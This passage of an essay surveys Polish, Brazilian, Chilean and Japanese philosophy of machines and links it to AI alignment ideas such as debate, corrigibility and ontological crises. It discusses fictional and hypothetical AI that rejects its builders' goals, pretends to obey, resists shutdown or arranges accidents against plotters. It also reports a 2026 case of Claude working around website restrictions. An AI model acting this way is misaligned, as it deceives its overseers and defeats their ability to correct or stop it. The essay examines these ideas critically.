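Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar, had raised an earlier version of this worry in French. Reviewing Wiener's *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* in December 1948, he imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a machine for governing. Wiener quoted the review at length in English in 1950. Wiener thought the machine itself was less dangerous than the people who might use it to control everyone else. In Lem's case, even the people in charge do not understand the machine, which makes it worse in that respect.

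Alignment researchers now study this problem as "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. They hoped that a person who could not find the flaw in a plan alone could recognise it when the opposing system pointed it out. Such a debate could help Lem's ministers, but only if they can understand the flaw and the two systems do not share it.

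*Summa Technologiae* was not published in English until 2013, in Joanna Zylinska's translation. By then English-language authors had independently made Lem's point about unverifiable advice, and researchers do not appear to have gone back to his book for it.

### Golem XIV

Lem's *Golem XIV* is about a machine that rejects its purpose. He published the first part in Polish in 1973 and the full text in 1981. In the story, the American military builds a series of ever more intelligent computers to plan its wars. Golem XIV, the last of the series, announces that it has no interest in the Pentagon's doctrine or in America's place in the world, and it holds to this even when its owners threaten to dismantle it. An even more powerful computer, Honest Annie, stops answering questions. Another tells its questioners that geopolitical problems are trivial compared with ontological ones, which concern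 what exists, and that the best guarantee of peace is universal disarmament. The military has spent a fortune on computers that do philosophy instead of planning wars. Golem passes to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where it lectures to scientists.

In the lectures, Golem explains that evolution produced human reason as a means of survival. People therefore find it natural for any mind to want to live, dominate and belong to a side. A constructed mind has no such history. Golem claims to have no personality of its own, though it can put one on to talk to people, and it is mainly interested in understanding more.

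Golem seems to contradict Bostrom's claim that capable agents have a reason to preserve their goals, but whether it does depends on what its goal was. If only the generals wanted American supremacy, and Golem's training gave it curiosity instead, it kept its own goal and ignored theirs. This is consistent with Bostrom's claim, and it is what alignment researchers fear, since the builders tried to instil one goal and got another. If Golem did want American supremacy for its own sake and reasoned its way out of it, the case is harder for Bostrom to explain, because a machine with that goal should have noticed that philosophy might weaken its commitment and avoided philosophy.

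Lem suggests why a machine might fail to preserve its goal as it becomes more intelligent. Golem describes the growth of intelligence as a climb past a series of barriers, and a mind below a barrier cannot know what it will be like above it. Two of the aims that Bostrom lists, preserving a goal and increasing intelligence, then conflict. Greater intelligence would help an agent achieve its goal, but the agent cannot become more intelligent without risking that goal. It might decide to stay as it is, or it might underestimate the risk.

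The goal may also stop making sense. "American supremacy" depends on seeing the world as a contest between nations. A mind with a much more accurate picture of the world may find nothing in it that clearly corresponds to the old goal, and would have to decide what to pursue instead. The American researcher Peter de Blanc, writing in English in 2011, called this problem an "ontological crisis". He proposed a mathematical method for translating an agent's goal from its old model of the world to its new one, but no method can guarantee a translation that the agent's designers would have approved.

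Golem's calm about being dismantled is less believable. Golem may lack the instinct to survive, but a curious machine has a reason to go on existing, because it can learn nothing once it is taken apart. It would do better to pretend to obey the generals. Lem seems to have seen some of this. In the afterword, a group that plots to destroy the computers suffers a series of improbable accidents, and Lem leaves open whether a computer arranged them.

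Marc E. Heine's English translation appeared in *Imaginary Magnitude* in 1984, twenty-four years before Omohundro's papers on instrumental goals. Many people who work on AI admire Lem, so some alignment researchers have surely read it. They do not seem to have built on Lem's account of a mind that outgrows its purpose, and de Blanc reached the most useful part of it in a different way.

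## Brazilian and Chilean theories of machines and autonomy, 1971 to 1985

The Brazilian philosopher Álvaro Vieira Pinto (1909–1987) held that a machine has only the purposes of the people who make and use it. He therefore thought it impossible for a machine to take up a purpose its builders never gave it, as Lem's Golem does. Vieira Pinto (2005) made this case in *O conceito de tecnologia* ("The Concept of Technology"), a posthumous work of more than 1,300 pages whose second volume deals with cybernetics.

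Vieira Pinto trained as a doctor before teaching the history of philosophy in Rio de Janeiro. After the military coup of 1964 he went into exile in Yugoslavia and then in Chile. Costa and Martins (2020) report in *Álvaro Vieira Pinto on the concept of technology* that he returned to Brazil in 1968, kept to his flat and translated Chomsky, Piaget and others under pseudonyms. He stated that he finished revising the book on 5 April 1973, and Costa and Martins think he probably wrote it in the late 1960s or early 1970s.

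### Why a machine makes no demands

Vieira Pinto thought that the noun "technology" misleads people. As Costa and Martins explain, people first call an act technical, then the person who performs it, and finally talk about "technique" as a thing, which can then seem to act by itself. He thought, for example, that blaming technology for the bombing of Hiroshima makes no sense and excuses the people who built and dropped the bomb.

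He called a machine a mediation, something that stands between people and what they want. A loom, for example, stands between a weaver and the cloth, and also between the weaver and the loom's owner, who sets the hours and the pay. An automatic loom changes how the two deal with each other, but it does not add a third party with interests of its own.

Vieira Pinto argues in *As perspectivas da tecnologia* ("The prospects of technology"), a late chapter of the book, that machines cannot plan their successors. To demand something, one has to perceive that something is lacking, and he thought that only people see the world that way. In his view, cybernetic machines carry out the operations people designed them for, and talk of machines that invent other machines is fantasy.

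Hans Jonas had made a similar point in English in 1953, writing that a self-steering torpedo serves a purpose but does not have one. Jonas goes further by explaining what the torpedo lacks. Living things have needs and die if they do not meet them, whereas nothing matters to a torpedo. Both arguments concern whether a machine is a subject. They do not bear on whether it has agency, since a torpedo can steer towards a ship without caring whether it hits.

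Vieira Pinto argued mainly against the British historian Arnold Toynbee, whose work he translated. Toynbee had written in 1969 that the present world war was between human personality and human technology. Vieira Pinto replied that there had never been any such "versus". He argued that soldiers hate the man who fires the enemy's cannon, not the cannon itself, and that instruments can turn against people only if somebody points them that way.

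Vieira Pinto also mocked the idea that people governed by an infallible computer would be free because a machine is not "anyone", so they would have no master. He said this turned dialectics into a pun. Anders had worried that people degrade themselves by obeying an electric brain, whereas Vieira Pinto thought they would be obeying the rich countries that supplied it.

### Who gains from talk of autonomy

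Vieira Pinto took the distinction between centre and periphery from the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch, who argued that countries exporting raw materials face increasingly poor terms of trade with those exporting manufactured goods. In the introduction to *O conceito de tecnologia*, Marcos Cezar de Freitas says that Vieira Pinto's question was what it means to work in the periphery while the centre dominates it economically and culturally.

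He answered that the centre exports two things under the name "cybernetics": a real science, which he admired and thought Brazil needed, and a story in which technology changes history by itself. People who believe the story wait for machines to end their poverty and forget that acquiring technology is a political decision. He described a "law" of controlled progress, by which rich countries pass on enough technology to turn poor countries into better customers, but never enough to make them rivals. The technical "assistance" that follows is often *assistência* in the other sense of the Portuguese word, attending as a spectator.

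A 2024 Canadian tribunal case illustrates the claim that calling a machine autonomous can obscure its owner's role. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a man that he could claim a discount for bereaved travellers after flying. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered Air Canada to pay him.

It is harder to say whether such talk keeps countries poor. Vieira Pinto wanted poor countries to invent and adapt their own technology and to bargain over the rest as they would over any other goods. Brazil tried a version of this, though not because of his unpublished book. From the 1970s the government reserved the small-computer market for Brazilian firms, and it made this policy law in 1984. Many engineers gained training under the policy, but customers paid high prices for outdated machines, and the government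 gave it up in the early 1990s. This suggests that politics can change who makes the machines, as Vieira Pinto thought, but also that the gap in knowledge between countries was real.

English-language authors have since made both halves of the argument independently. In 2010 the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued that people own robots and determine their goals, and that treating robots as persons lets their makers escape responsibility. In 2020 the Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane described how Western companies sell AI to African countries as a cure for social problems while creating dependence on their products.

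### Tools that nobody aimed

Vieira Pinto wrote that the bullet follows the trajectory of thought, but a landmine may not. If a soldier lays one to protect his village and it kills his neighbour years later, its purpose still came entirely from people, since an army wanted it, a factory built it and the soldier chose the spot, but nobody aimed it at the neighbour.

A system whose purposes have a social origin can still act against its makers' wishes, since people may lose the ability to direct or withdraw those purposes. Vieira Pinto conflated the origin of a purpose with control over it because the tools he had in mind, such as cannons and looms, do little until someone operates them.

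The gap is wider in systems that learn. Developers reward a model for finishing tasks, and the model may learn to treat restrictions as obstacles. The causes of this behaviour are entirely human, including the developers' choice of rewards and the competition that rushed them. When Claude worked around restrictions on real websites, as Anthropic reported in October 2026, no one had told it to.

Vieira Pinto could call this an accident and say the system's builders must answer for it. He would be right about responsibility, but knowing whom to blame does not make a system controllable, and its owners may be as surprised as everyone else. His criticism also does not apply to Wiener and Bostrom, who describe machines that cause harm by pursuing purposes people gave them.

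Vieira Pinto's argument against technological prophets also counts against his own view of future machines. The prophets say that technology is changing ever faster and also that they know what it will be like. He reasoned that the faster it changes, the less anyone can say about it. This is a fair reply to detailed visions of the future, although a forecaster can sometimes predict how fast or cheap machines will become without knowing how they will work. But Vieira Pinto was also making a forecast when he wrote that future machines will not differ in essence from present ones, because they will still be machines. If the future is as open as he said, he could not rule out a machine that nobody can direct.

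### Vieira Pinto against artificial general intelligence

Brazilian scholars began studying the book after 2005, and Naranjo Borja (2022) reviewed it in Spanish for an Ecuadorian journal, under the title *O conceito de tecnologia, vols. 1 y 2*. Since 2024, several authors have used it to argue against the claims of AI companies. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that matches or exceeds people at almost any intellectual task.

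Furtado and Evangelista (2025), in *Inteligência Artificial Geral* ("Artificial General Intelligence"), start from OpenAI's 2023 announcement that it wanted AGI to benefit all of humanity. They observe that people argue over whether AGI is feasible but seldom ask whether it is inevitable. They take from Vieira Pinto the idea that companies sell a machine as a cure for everything while using it to dominate and exploit. In their view, the promise of AGI turns political problems into engineering problems and makes the companies that own the systems look like humanity's natural leaders.

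Polo (2024), in *O pensamento de que a máquina é pensante* ("The thought that the machine is a thinking one"), compares AI with the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess "automaton" with a player hidden inside. Amazon gave the same name to a website where people do small tasks for low pay, and advertised it as "artificial artificial intelligence". Polo borrows the observation that people who call a machine autonomous have often overlooked the people who do the work.

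Some of their premises about AI no longer hold. Polo writes that machines cannot create and only reproduce patterns. But the counterexample that Claude found for the invariant subspace problem was new, and no human mathematician supplied it. Furtado and Evangelista class ChatGPT with chess programs as "narrow" AI, which can do specific tasks. That description was already strained for a system that could write essays and code, and current models also carry out long tasks with little supervision. They rely on a 2007 definition of AGI that includes having thoughts, worries and feelings of its own. But a system could exceed people at every kind of work without having any feelings, so doubts about machine feelings are no reason to doubt that companies will build such a system.

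The political argument made by Vieira Pinto's Brazilian readers depends less on these premises than they suppose. Who owns AGI matters far more if companies can build it than if they are selling an illusion, so these readers would have a stronger case if they stopped arguing that the machines cannot do much.

The revival has also reached schools. Martins and Jardim (2025), in *Técnica e tecnologia* ("Technique and Technology"), use the book's first four chapters to explain the machine as a product of social relations.

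### Flusser and the camera's programme

Vilém Flusser (1920–1991), who was writing in São Paulo during the same years, thought it was a mistake to look for the owner behind the machine. He had fled Prague after the German occupation, reached Brazil in 1940 and moved back to Europe in 1972. He set out his theory of the apparatus most fully in a short book on photography.

Flusser used "apparatus" to mean a device or organisation that works through a set of possibilities, which he called its programme. A camera's programme contains every photograph the camera can take. Photographers can intend only what the camera allows, though they believe they use it to carry out their own intentions. Ambitious ones hunt for pictures that nobody has taken with it yet, and in doing so they carry out the programme. Flusser called such people functionaries, because they operate the apparatus without knowing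 what goes on inside it.

The programme can absorb even rebellion. Suppose a photographer tries to escape the camera's limits by shaking it during a long exposure, and discovers a beautiful effect. Others copy the effect, the manufacturer notices, and the next model has a button for it, so the photographer has helped to improve the product.

Flusser argued that the camera factory also follows a programme, that of the photographic industry, which follows that of the economy, and so on with no final programmer. Vieira Pinto would have asked who owns the factory, but Flusser thought that critics who looked for capitalists secretly in control were almost superstitious. In his view, the people who made the first apparatuses had intentions, but the apparatuses now run without those intentions.

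This improves on Vieira Pinto's account by explaining how purposes can come from society yet belong to nobody in particular. But it is too strong, because people can change one level of the hierarchy even if nobody controls all of it. Since 2004, for example, South Korean standards have required phone cameras to click so that people can hear when someone is photographing them.

Flusser believed that freedom was possible and that it meant playing against the apparatus by making it do things its programme does not include, as the photographer with the shaking camera did. But this freedom does not last long if each such trick is then built into the camera as a function.

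The American political theorist Langdon Winner had already described part of this in 1977 as "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. A version of the problem later appeared in alignment research, in which a system that learns to satisfy people can succeed by making them easier to satisfy. In 2022 Micah Carroll and colleagues proposed ways to estimate how a system that recommends videos or articles changes what its users want, and to penalise it for doing so. Their work does not seem to have drawn on Flusser.

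Language cannot be the reason, because Flusser's photography book came out in English in 1984, a year after the German edition. Photographers and media theorists read it. Flusser wrote in German, Portuguese, English and French, and he rewrote his texts as he translated them because each language led him to different thoughts. Sometimes he then translated the result back into the original language. The Portuguese version of the photography book, published in 1985, has a different title, *Filosofia da caixa preta* ("Philosophy of the Black Box").

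### Machines that produce themselves

Vieira Pinto and Flusser asked whose purposes a machine serves, but the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described living things as machines that serve no purpose. In *De máquinas y seres vivos* ("On Machines and Living Beings"), published in 1973, they called living things machines because the relations among a living thing's parts explain how it works, without any special life force.

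They named the organisation of living things *autopoiesis*, from the Greek for "self" and "making". A system is autopoietic if it is a network of processes that produces components, and those components do two things:

1. By interacting, they keep regenerating the network that produced them.
2. They form the system's boundary, and so make it a distinct thing in the space where it exists.

A cell meets both conditions. Its chemical reactions produce enzymes and the materials of its membrane. The enzymes keep the reactions going, and the membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together for the reactions to continue. If the reactions stop, the membrane decays.

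Maturana and Varela called machines that produce something other than themselves *allopoietic*. A car, for example, produces movement, and its pistons come from a factory that operates independently of it. The ability to copy itself does not make a machine autopoietic, or self-producing. Von Neumann's self-copying machine makes another machine but need not keep renewing its own parts. Nor is reproduction necessary for life, since a mule is alive but cannot reproduce.

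In 1974 Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published a computer model of autopoiesis. Particles move on a grid. A catalyst joins pairs of them into links, the links bond into a chain, and the chain can close around the catalyst like a membrane. Links decay at random, and new ones formed inside can repair the gap. In 1997 Varela and Barry McMullin found that the published description had left out a rule in the original program. Without that rule, free links inside the membrane bonded to one another too early and were no longer available for repairs.

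### What self-production says about artificial autonomy

Maturana and Varela defined autonomy through self-production, or autopoiesis. An autopoietic system is autonomous because it subordinates every change to maintaining its own organisation. Strictly speaking, the system has no purpose, not even to maintain itself. An observer who watches a bacterium swim towards sugar says that it does so in order to feed, but for Maturana and Varela this purpose exists only in the observer's description.

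By this standard no AI system in 2026 is autonomous, because factories make its chips, power stations supply its electricity and engineers replace what breaks. Maturana and Varela saw no reason in principle why people could not build a living system, which would meet the standard, and they thought it foolish to fear that life would lose its wonder if people did.

A system can have autonomy in this sense without agency, and vice versa. A bacterium maintains itself but cannot plan, while Bostrom's pi machine plans extremely well and would have a reason to preserve itself even though it produces none of its own parts. Proving that a machine is allopoietic therefore does not show that it is safe.

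The definition is still useful for thinking about AI risk because it draws attention to what a machine depends on. An AI that needs people to run its power stations has a strong reason to keep those people alive, whatever its goal. If it ran the mines, chip factories and power stations itself, that reason would disappear. The industrial network would then have something like the organisation of a cell, although unlike Maturana and Varela's bacterium, it would also have a goal.

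Varela later changed his mind about purposes. In a 2002 English-language paper that drew on Jonas, he and the German biologist Andreas Weber argued that organisms really have purposes, because they must keep producing themselves or die. This argument gives Vieira Pinto's claim that machines make no demands a better foundation, but it also limits the claim, since a machine that had to keep itself going in the same way might make demands.

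### How autopoiesis reached AI research

Maturana and Varela both had doctorates from Harvard and could write in English. Maturana had worked out much of his theory of cognition in a 1970 report for the Biological Computer Laboratory in Illinois, where Günther then worked. Heinz von Foerster, the laboratory's director, helped them publish the 1974 paper. *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980) included the whole book in English.

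Fernando Flores, a Chilean politician, carried the idea into AI. In July 1971, as a young official in Salvador Allende's socialist government, he invited the British cyberneticist Stafford Beer to help run Chile's nationalised industries. Their project, Cybersyn, was to link factories to a control room in Santiago. Beer came to know Maturana and Varela and later wrote a preface for the English edition of their book. After the coup of September 1973, the military imprisoned Flores for three years. He then left for California, where he met Terry Winograd of Stanford University.

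Winograd was an unlikely convert. He had written SHRDLU, one of the most admired AI programs of the early 1970s, which followed typed English instructions to move blocks around in a simulated world. Winograd and Flores published *Understanding Computers and Cognition* in 1986. They combined Maturana's biology with Heidegger's philosophy and with the theory of speech acts, which studies what people do by saying things. Their argument against AI runs roughly as follows:

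1. An outside event can trigger a change in a living system, but the system's own structure determines what the change will be.
2. Knowing is therefore not having an inner picture of the world. It is the ability to act suitably, which a system gets from a long history of interacting with its surroundings.
3. An AI program works with a picture of the world that programmers have written for it. It is blind to whatever they did not anticipate.
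4. To use language is to take on commitments, as when someone promises to be at a meeting. A computer cannot commit itself to anything, so it does not understand language.

They concluded that programmers should build tools to help people keep track of their commitments to one another.

The third step described SHRDLU well but does not describe language models, which learn from examples and handle many situations that no programmer foresaw. The first two steps hold up better, because in a neural network, too, the same training example produces different changes depending on the network's existing structure, and what the network learns comes from a long history of such changes.

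The fourth step depends on what one means by understanding. A language model can explain what a promise is and draft a good one, but this doesn't settle whether it can be held to the promise. In the Air Canada case, the chatbot made the statement and the airline had to honour it, as Winograd and Flores would have expected. Their point concerns responsibility, so a more capable model would not refute it.

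English-speaking readers took up autopoiesis in several other fields. In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch developed a theory of cognition as something organisms do with their bodies. Researchers in artificial life tried to build self-producing systems. Alignment researchers have used the idea less.

Vieira Pinto's book had none of these advantages. It had not been published in Portuguese, let alone translated. Military coups had driven both Vieira Pinto and Flores from their countries. Flores ended up near Stanford, where he could explain his theory to a famous computer scientist. Vieira Pinto, however, returned to Brazil under the dictatorship, stopped appearing in public and translated thousands of pages by foreign authors into Portuguese.

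## Japanese philosophy of robots and shared agency, 1970 to 2026

In "Robotto no mōshibun" ("A Robot's Objection"), an essay that the Japanese philosopher Shōzō Ōmori (1921–1997) included in a 1981 book, a robot demands that people stop saying it has no mind. Vieira Pinto, by contrast, thought that machines make no demands. The people in the essay are disappointed with robots because they think a robot only acts as if it had a *kokoro*, a word that covers both heart and mind. The robot objects that they are wrong.

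### How people come to credit others with minds

Suppose a woman sees her brother hold his cheek and groan. She cannot feel his toothache. Ōmori rejected the usual account, that she infers it from her own case because her tooth hurts when she groans like that. He objected that she can never check the inference and that it generalises from one person to everybody else. He thought she treats her brother as someone in pain because that is how people live with one another. He was willing to call this a kind of animism, the attitude that finds minds in trees and stones.

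Ōmori held that whether something has a mind, be it a person or a stone, depends on how others live with it. In his view, if people came to share their lives with robots, comforting them and taking offence at them, the robots would have minds in the same sense as people do, and no fact about their circuits could prove otherwise.

Ōmori's theory works better as an account of how people recognise minds than of what minds are. A prisoner whose guards treat him as an object still feels pain. Ōmori could call the guards cruel, but he could not easily say that they are mistaken, because in his theory there is no separate fact about the prisoner's mind for them to get wrong. The opposite error, treating a mindless thing as if it had a mind, is now more common, since companies can design chatbots that lonely users will treat as friends. If living with a thing is enough to give it a mind, a company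 could give its chatbots minds by selling enough of them.

Ōmori's essay does not appear to have been published in English, but English readers already had a similar argument from the American philosopher Hilary Putnam, who wrote in 1964 that whether robots are conscious must be decided rather than discovered. For Ōmori, the answer depends less on a decision than on the slow growth of a way of life. The American philosopher David Gunkel later came closer to Ōmori's view. Tachibana (2023), a Japanese conference paper, explains that Gunkel draws on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas and starts from how people can and should respond to a robot built to be socially intelligent.

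### People as machines and robots as Buddhas

Hyakudai Sakamoto argued in *Ningen kikairon no tetsugaku* ("The Philosophy of the Human Machine", 1980) that people are machines, as the French physician La Mettrie had in 1747. If they are, being a machine does not rule out having a mind, for robots or for people, though the argument does not show which machines have minds.

The engineer Masahiro Mori is best known for his 1970 essay on the "uncanny valley", the eeriness of robots that look almost human. In *The Buddha in the Robot*, published in English in 1981, he argued that robots have Buddha-nature, the potential for awakening that many Japanese Buddhists find in everything. In *Hybridity of robotics and Buddhism*, Kimura (2015) tries to understand Mori's remark that "a robot is already enlightened".

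Mori's writing about the ego is one way to understand it. He wrote that machines have no ego and so do not behave wildly, whereas people do terrible things out of selfish desire. Robots have never had the desire that Buddhists try to free themselves from.

A machine's lack of selfishness does not rule out AI risk, because Bostrom's pi machine has a reason to avoid shutdown without being selfish. A Buddhist might reply that clinging to one goal whatever happens is a form of attachment, so the machine is not free of ego in the Buddhist sense. On this view, engineers would need to build machines that hold their goals loosely. Alignment researchers have a similar aim called "corrigibility", which means that an AI lets people correct it or shut it down. They reached the idea independently of Mori, although his book had been available in English for more than thirty years.

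### Emotion and blame

*Robotto no kokoro* ("The Robot's Mind", 2001), by the philosopher Masayoshi Shibata, examines through seven stories whether a robot could have a mind. Shibata thought it could, and he considered emotion part of the question. The Canadian philosopher Ronald de Sousa had explained in English in 1987 why an intelligent machine might need emotions. A robot that enters a burning building to fetch a battery could consider endless facts, including the colour of the walls, and never move. In people, fear prevents this by drawing their attention to the fire.

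Language models now pick out what is relevant in most everyday situations, although nobody built fear into them. Either they have something that serves the same function as emotion, or picking out what is relevant does not require it. In both cases, their success does not show whether they feel anything.

In their 2017 textbook *Robotto kara no rinrigaku nyūmon* ("An Introduction to Ethics from Robots"), Minao Kukita, Nobutsugu Kanzaki and Taku Sasaki use robots to teach moral philosophy, since anyone who wants to build a robot that acts well first has to say what acting well is. They also ask whether a robot could be a moral agent and who is responsible when it does harm.

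In English, the philosopher Andreas Matthias had called this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. Suppose a hospital robot learns from its work on the wards and then gives a patient the wrong dose. Its makers could not have predicted the error, the nurses could not have prevented it, and it makes little sense to punish the robot. The law can decide in advance who must pay, as it does when it holds owners liable for dangerous animals, but compensating the patient's family does not establish who is to blame.

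### Deguchi's argument that nobody acts alone

Discussions of the gap usually assume that there is some particular person or machine that acted. Yasuo Deguchi, a philosopher at Kyoto University, denies this. His theory, Self-as-We, is the most developed Japanese account of shared agency between people and machines. Deguchi (2018), in *Self as We and Its Implications for Our Ways of Life*, traced it partly to the Buddhist idea of a "true self", which Kitarō Nishida and other philosophers of the Kyoto School had studied. Deguchi (2025), in *The WE-turn of Action*, sets out an argument that does not depend on Buddhism:

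1. Nobody can perform a bodily action alone. A cyclist needs a bicycle, a road, the people who invented and built them, oxygen and gravity.
2. The doer of an action is whatever is both necessary and sufficient for it. In sumo the doer is the pair of wrestlers, because one wrestler is not enough and a spectator is not needed.
3. A doer does not have to be conscious of acting, as long as it includes someone who is.
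4. The cyclist is necessary for the ride but not sufficient. The doer is therefore the whole system of necessary agents, which Deguchi calls "WE".

Deguchi calls anything that contributes to the action an "agent", even a stone. The third step of his argument excludes typhoons, which cause a great deal but have no conscious member. It also lets him say that the group acts without claiming that it has a mind. He cites Licklider, who wrote that a partnership of people and computers would think as no human brain ever had. Because he holds that thinking needs a body, Deguchi applies the argument to thought as well and replaces "I think" with "we think".

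The sumo example undermines the bicycle example. Two wrestlers cannot wrestle without oxygen, gravity and a floor, so by the standard Deguchi applies to cycling, they are not sufficient for a sumo match either. If he may take such conditions for granted in sumo, he may also take them for granted in cycling, and then the cyclist acts alone. The argument does show that people depend on far more than they notice, but they can depend on something without acting jointly with it.

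Deguchi offers the group mainly as a guideline for living and takes no position on whether it really exists, so the guideline can be useful even if the proof behind it fails. Its value then depends on how people who follow it would treat one another and their machines.

### Who answers for what the group does

If the group acts, it is responsible for what it does. Critics can object that this view benefits AI companies, since a company whose product hurts someone could say that the product, the user and the road share responsibility.

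Deguchi (2024), in *人〈わたし〉と人格をもったAI〈e-ひと〉が共生する〈WE社会〉へ* ("Towards a WE society where people live with AI that has personhood"), guards against this by saying that members do not bear equal responsibility and that people must weight their shares. In later lecture slides, *人とAIのあるべき関係* ("The proper relationship between people and AI"), he offers a starting point for this weighting by dividing members into active agents, which have moral awareness and a will, and passive agents, which do not. He classes today's AI as passive, along with stones and animals. Its only duty is to be used well, and it depends entirely on active agents to fulfil that duty. A company therefore cannot pass blame to a present-day chatbot.

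This answers the crudest version of the objection, but Deguchi gives no rule for dividing responsibility among the people. When a driverless car kills a pedestrian, the manufacturer, the passenger and the regulator can each argue for a small share, and the manufacturer can probably afford the best lawyers to do so. The pedestrian is also a member of the group, because the collision could not have happened without her, so the scheme needs to allow for members who bear no responsibility.

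The difficulty grows if AI becomes an active agent. Deguchi would give an AI with personhood the same rights and duties as a person, including the right to own property and to vote. He would also give every artefact a right not to be discarded without a special reason, and would punish a bad AI by taking that right away. This punishment wouldn't require building machines that can suffer. But a company loses little by deleting a model if its successor is ready, so the punishment might deter nobody, and the company would have to stay liable too.

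Deguchi compares people who create an AI with personhood to parents, who must raise children who will one day be stronger than they are. Anyone who designs such an AI should therefore plan from the start how to treat it and bring it up.

The French sociologist Bruno Latour had made the central point in English in 1994, arguing that when someone shoots, the person and the gun together form a new agent, and that all the contributors share responsibility. Unlike Deguchi's version, Latour's does not require a conscious member or include a scheme of rights.

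### Masters, slaves and an empty centre

Deguchi acknowledges that a "we" can be worse than an "I". A bad WE, in his account, excludes outsiders and oppresses its own members. In one form, some members occupy the centre and make all the others serve them, as in a dictatorship. He counts treating AI as a slave as another case, and cites Joanna Bryson's 2010 argument that people should own robots as an example. He also rejects making AI the master. In a good WE, the centre stays empty. People and other moral agents stand close to it and their interests take priority, but nobody exists only to serve them.

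The 2024 slides compare the fear that powerful AI will oppress people with a master's fear of a slave revolt. On this view, people who have this fear already assume that one side must dominate. Simondon had said something similar, and both are open to the objection that an AI could displace people without resenting them.

Deguchi's own plans for AI contain a risk that he does not discuss. He describes a series of versions, starting with a health app that has a fixed goal, the user's health, and a fixed means, a balanced diet. The second version can change the means and recommend exercise instead. The third can replace health with another value, put society's interests above the user's and refuse to cooperate. A later version is a moral agent, which Deguchi contrasts with a "moral vending machine" that deserves no praise for doing good because it cannot do anything else. The last version fears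 its own death.

Alignment researchers try to keep AI from having several of these properties. An AI that can choose new final goals may choose bad ones, and one that fears death has a motive to resist shutdown whatever its other goals. Deguchi is right that praise makes sense only for someone who could have done wrong, but people can benefit from a medical AI without praising it, and they could prefer the vending machine.

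He is stricter than this plan suggests, because he also says people have no right to make artefacts they cannot control. He thinks they should not create an AI with personhood until they can expect to raise it not to oppress the weak, which comes close to calling for a moratorium. The demand for control fits awkwardly with another of his principles, that nobody can fully control any other agent whose help they need. Taken strictly, the two principles would forbid making any artefact that counts as such an agent, even a bicycle. He needs to say how much control is enough, which is what alignment researchers and their critics argue about.

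### Keeping the final say

Deguchi's later slides discuss "human unemployment", his term for people losing their sense of worth, and not only their jobs, when AI surpasses them in intelligence. One of his two answers is that people should base their worth on something AI cannot take away. He argues that each person is indispensable to every "WE" they belong to, because without an "I" there is no "WE". But being indispensable in this sense requires very little, since even a person who only watches while a machine decides everything is a member of some group.

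He partly repairs this by insisting that people keep the final say in decisions that matter to them. They may decide together with an AI, as they would with relatives or colleagues, but a joint decision is a sham if the AI has manipulated them or made them dependent on it. People therefore need more than a formal power to refuse. Lem's ministers would be a hard case for this view, because they could overrule their machine but had no grounds for doing so, even though nobody had manipulated them.

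Deguchi's second answer comes from physics. Since the mid-nineteenth century, physicists have measured quantities such as the speed of light by several methods and got different results. Every method has a bias that nobody can detect by using that method alone, so physicists combine many methods and let the errors cancel. Deguchi argues that people and AI each have their own biases and will need each other to correct them, however intelligent AI becomes.

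Averaging human and AI answers helps only under certain conditions. If an AI overestimates a quantity by 1 and people underestimate it by 9, the average is too low by 4, which is worse than the AI's answer alone. People would then have to trust the AI more, perhaps eventually almost entirely. Several AI systems built in different ways might also correct one another without human help. Deguchi recognises that people and AI must also stay different for averaging to help, and therefore rejects Turing's test as a goal for AI. But language models learn from human writing and already share many human biases.

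Until 2025 Deguchi published this work almost entirely in Japanese, and it reached people outside philosophy. According to Hitachi Hyoron's *第6回日立京大ラボ・京都大学シンポジウム 人とAIの＜WE＞社会* (2024), more than 600 people attended a symposium on a WE society of people and AI, in person or online. Alignment researchers do not appear to have used his theory, and the main English statement of it is recent.

### Morioka and Yamakawa

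Masahiro Morioka asks what an AI would need to decide for itself what matters in a situation. His "Artificial Intelligence and Contemporary Philosophy" compares three approaches. Followers of Heidegger hold that people notice what is relevant because they are already involved in the world. Hans Jonas argues that living things are involved in the world because they must keep taking in matter or die. The third approach draws on slime mould, a brainless organism. In 2000, Japanese researchers showed that it could find the shortest path through a maze between two pieces of food.

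An AI that had to keep itself alive might have its own sense of what matters, and it would have its own reason to resist being switched off. The approach that could produce the most lifelike intelligence may therefore be among the most dangerous. Language models weaken the case for taking this risk, because they are good at picking out what is relevant without having a metabolism.

Morioka's paper reached English readers late, partly because of translation and partly because the pandemic and other problems delayed publication. It appeared in English in *Artificial Intelligence, Robots, and Philosophy* (2023), a special issue whose contributors had finished their papers in spring 2020.

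Morioka has also returned to Ōmori's problem. In *The Sense of Someone Appearing There*, which he published in English in 2023 and translated into Japanese in 2024, he examines the feeling that someone is present in a dead relative's belongings or in a skilfully made humanoid robot. He calls what appears an "animated persona". This improves on Ōmori, because a widow can sense her husband in his old coat, or a user can sense a person in a chatbot, without believing that the coat or the chatbot has a mind.

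In his Post-Singularity Symbiosis programme, the AI researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa examines how people could survive and live well if they fail to control superintelligence. He divides the work into studying what superintelligence would be like, guiding it towards values that favour coexistence, and strengthening human beings. His 2025 "Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto" presents coexistence among different kinds of intelligence as a goal in its own right.

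The programme usefully makes people plan for failure. But once a superintelligence no longer needed people to run its power stations, it would spare them only if it had another reason, and people would have to give it that reason while they could still influence it. Much of the guidance would therefore have to happen before control fails, which makes it a form of alignment. Bostrom had drawn a related distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), between limiting what an AI can do and shaping its goals. Yamakawa also writes in English, including on LessWrong, a forum that many alignment researchers read, so language does not explain his separation from the field.

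### Does animism make Japan friendly to robots?

Foreign journalists and some Japanese engineers explain Japan's interest in robots through religion. In Shinto, spirits inhabit mountains, trees and made objects, and according to a Japanese Buddhist saying, even plants and the land can attain Buddhahood. Gygi notes in *Robot Companions* that some anthropologists attribute the acceptance of robots to an "animist unconscious", a phrase from the American anthropologist Anne Allison.

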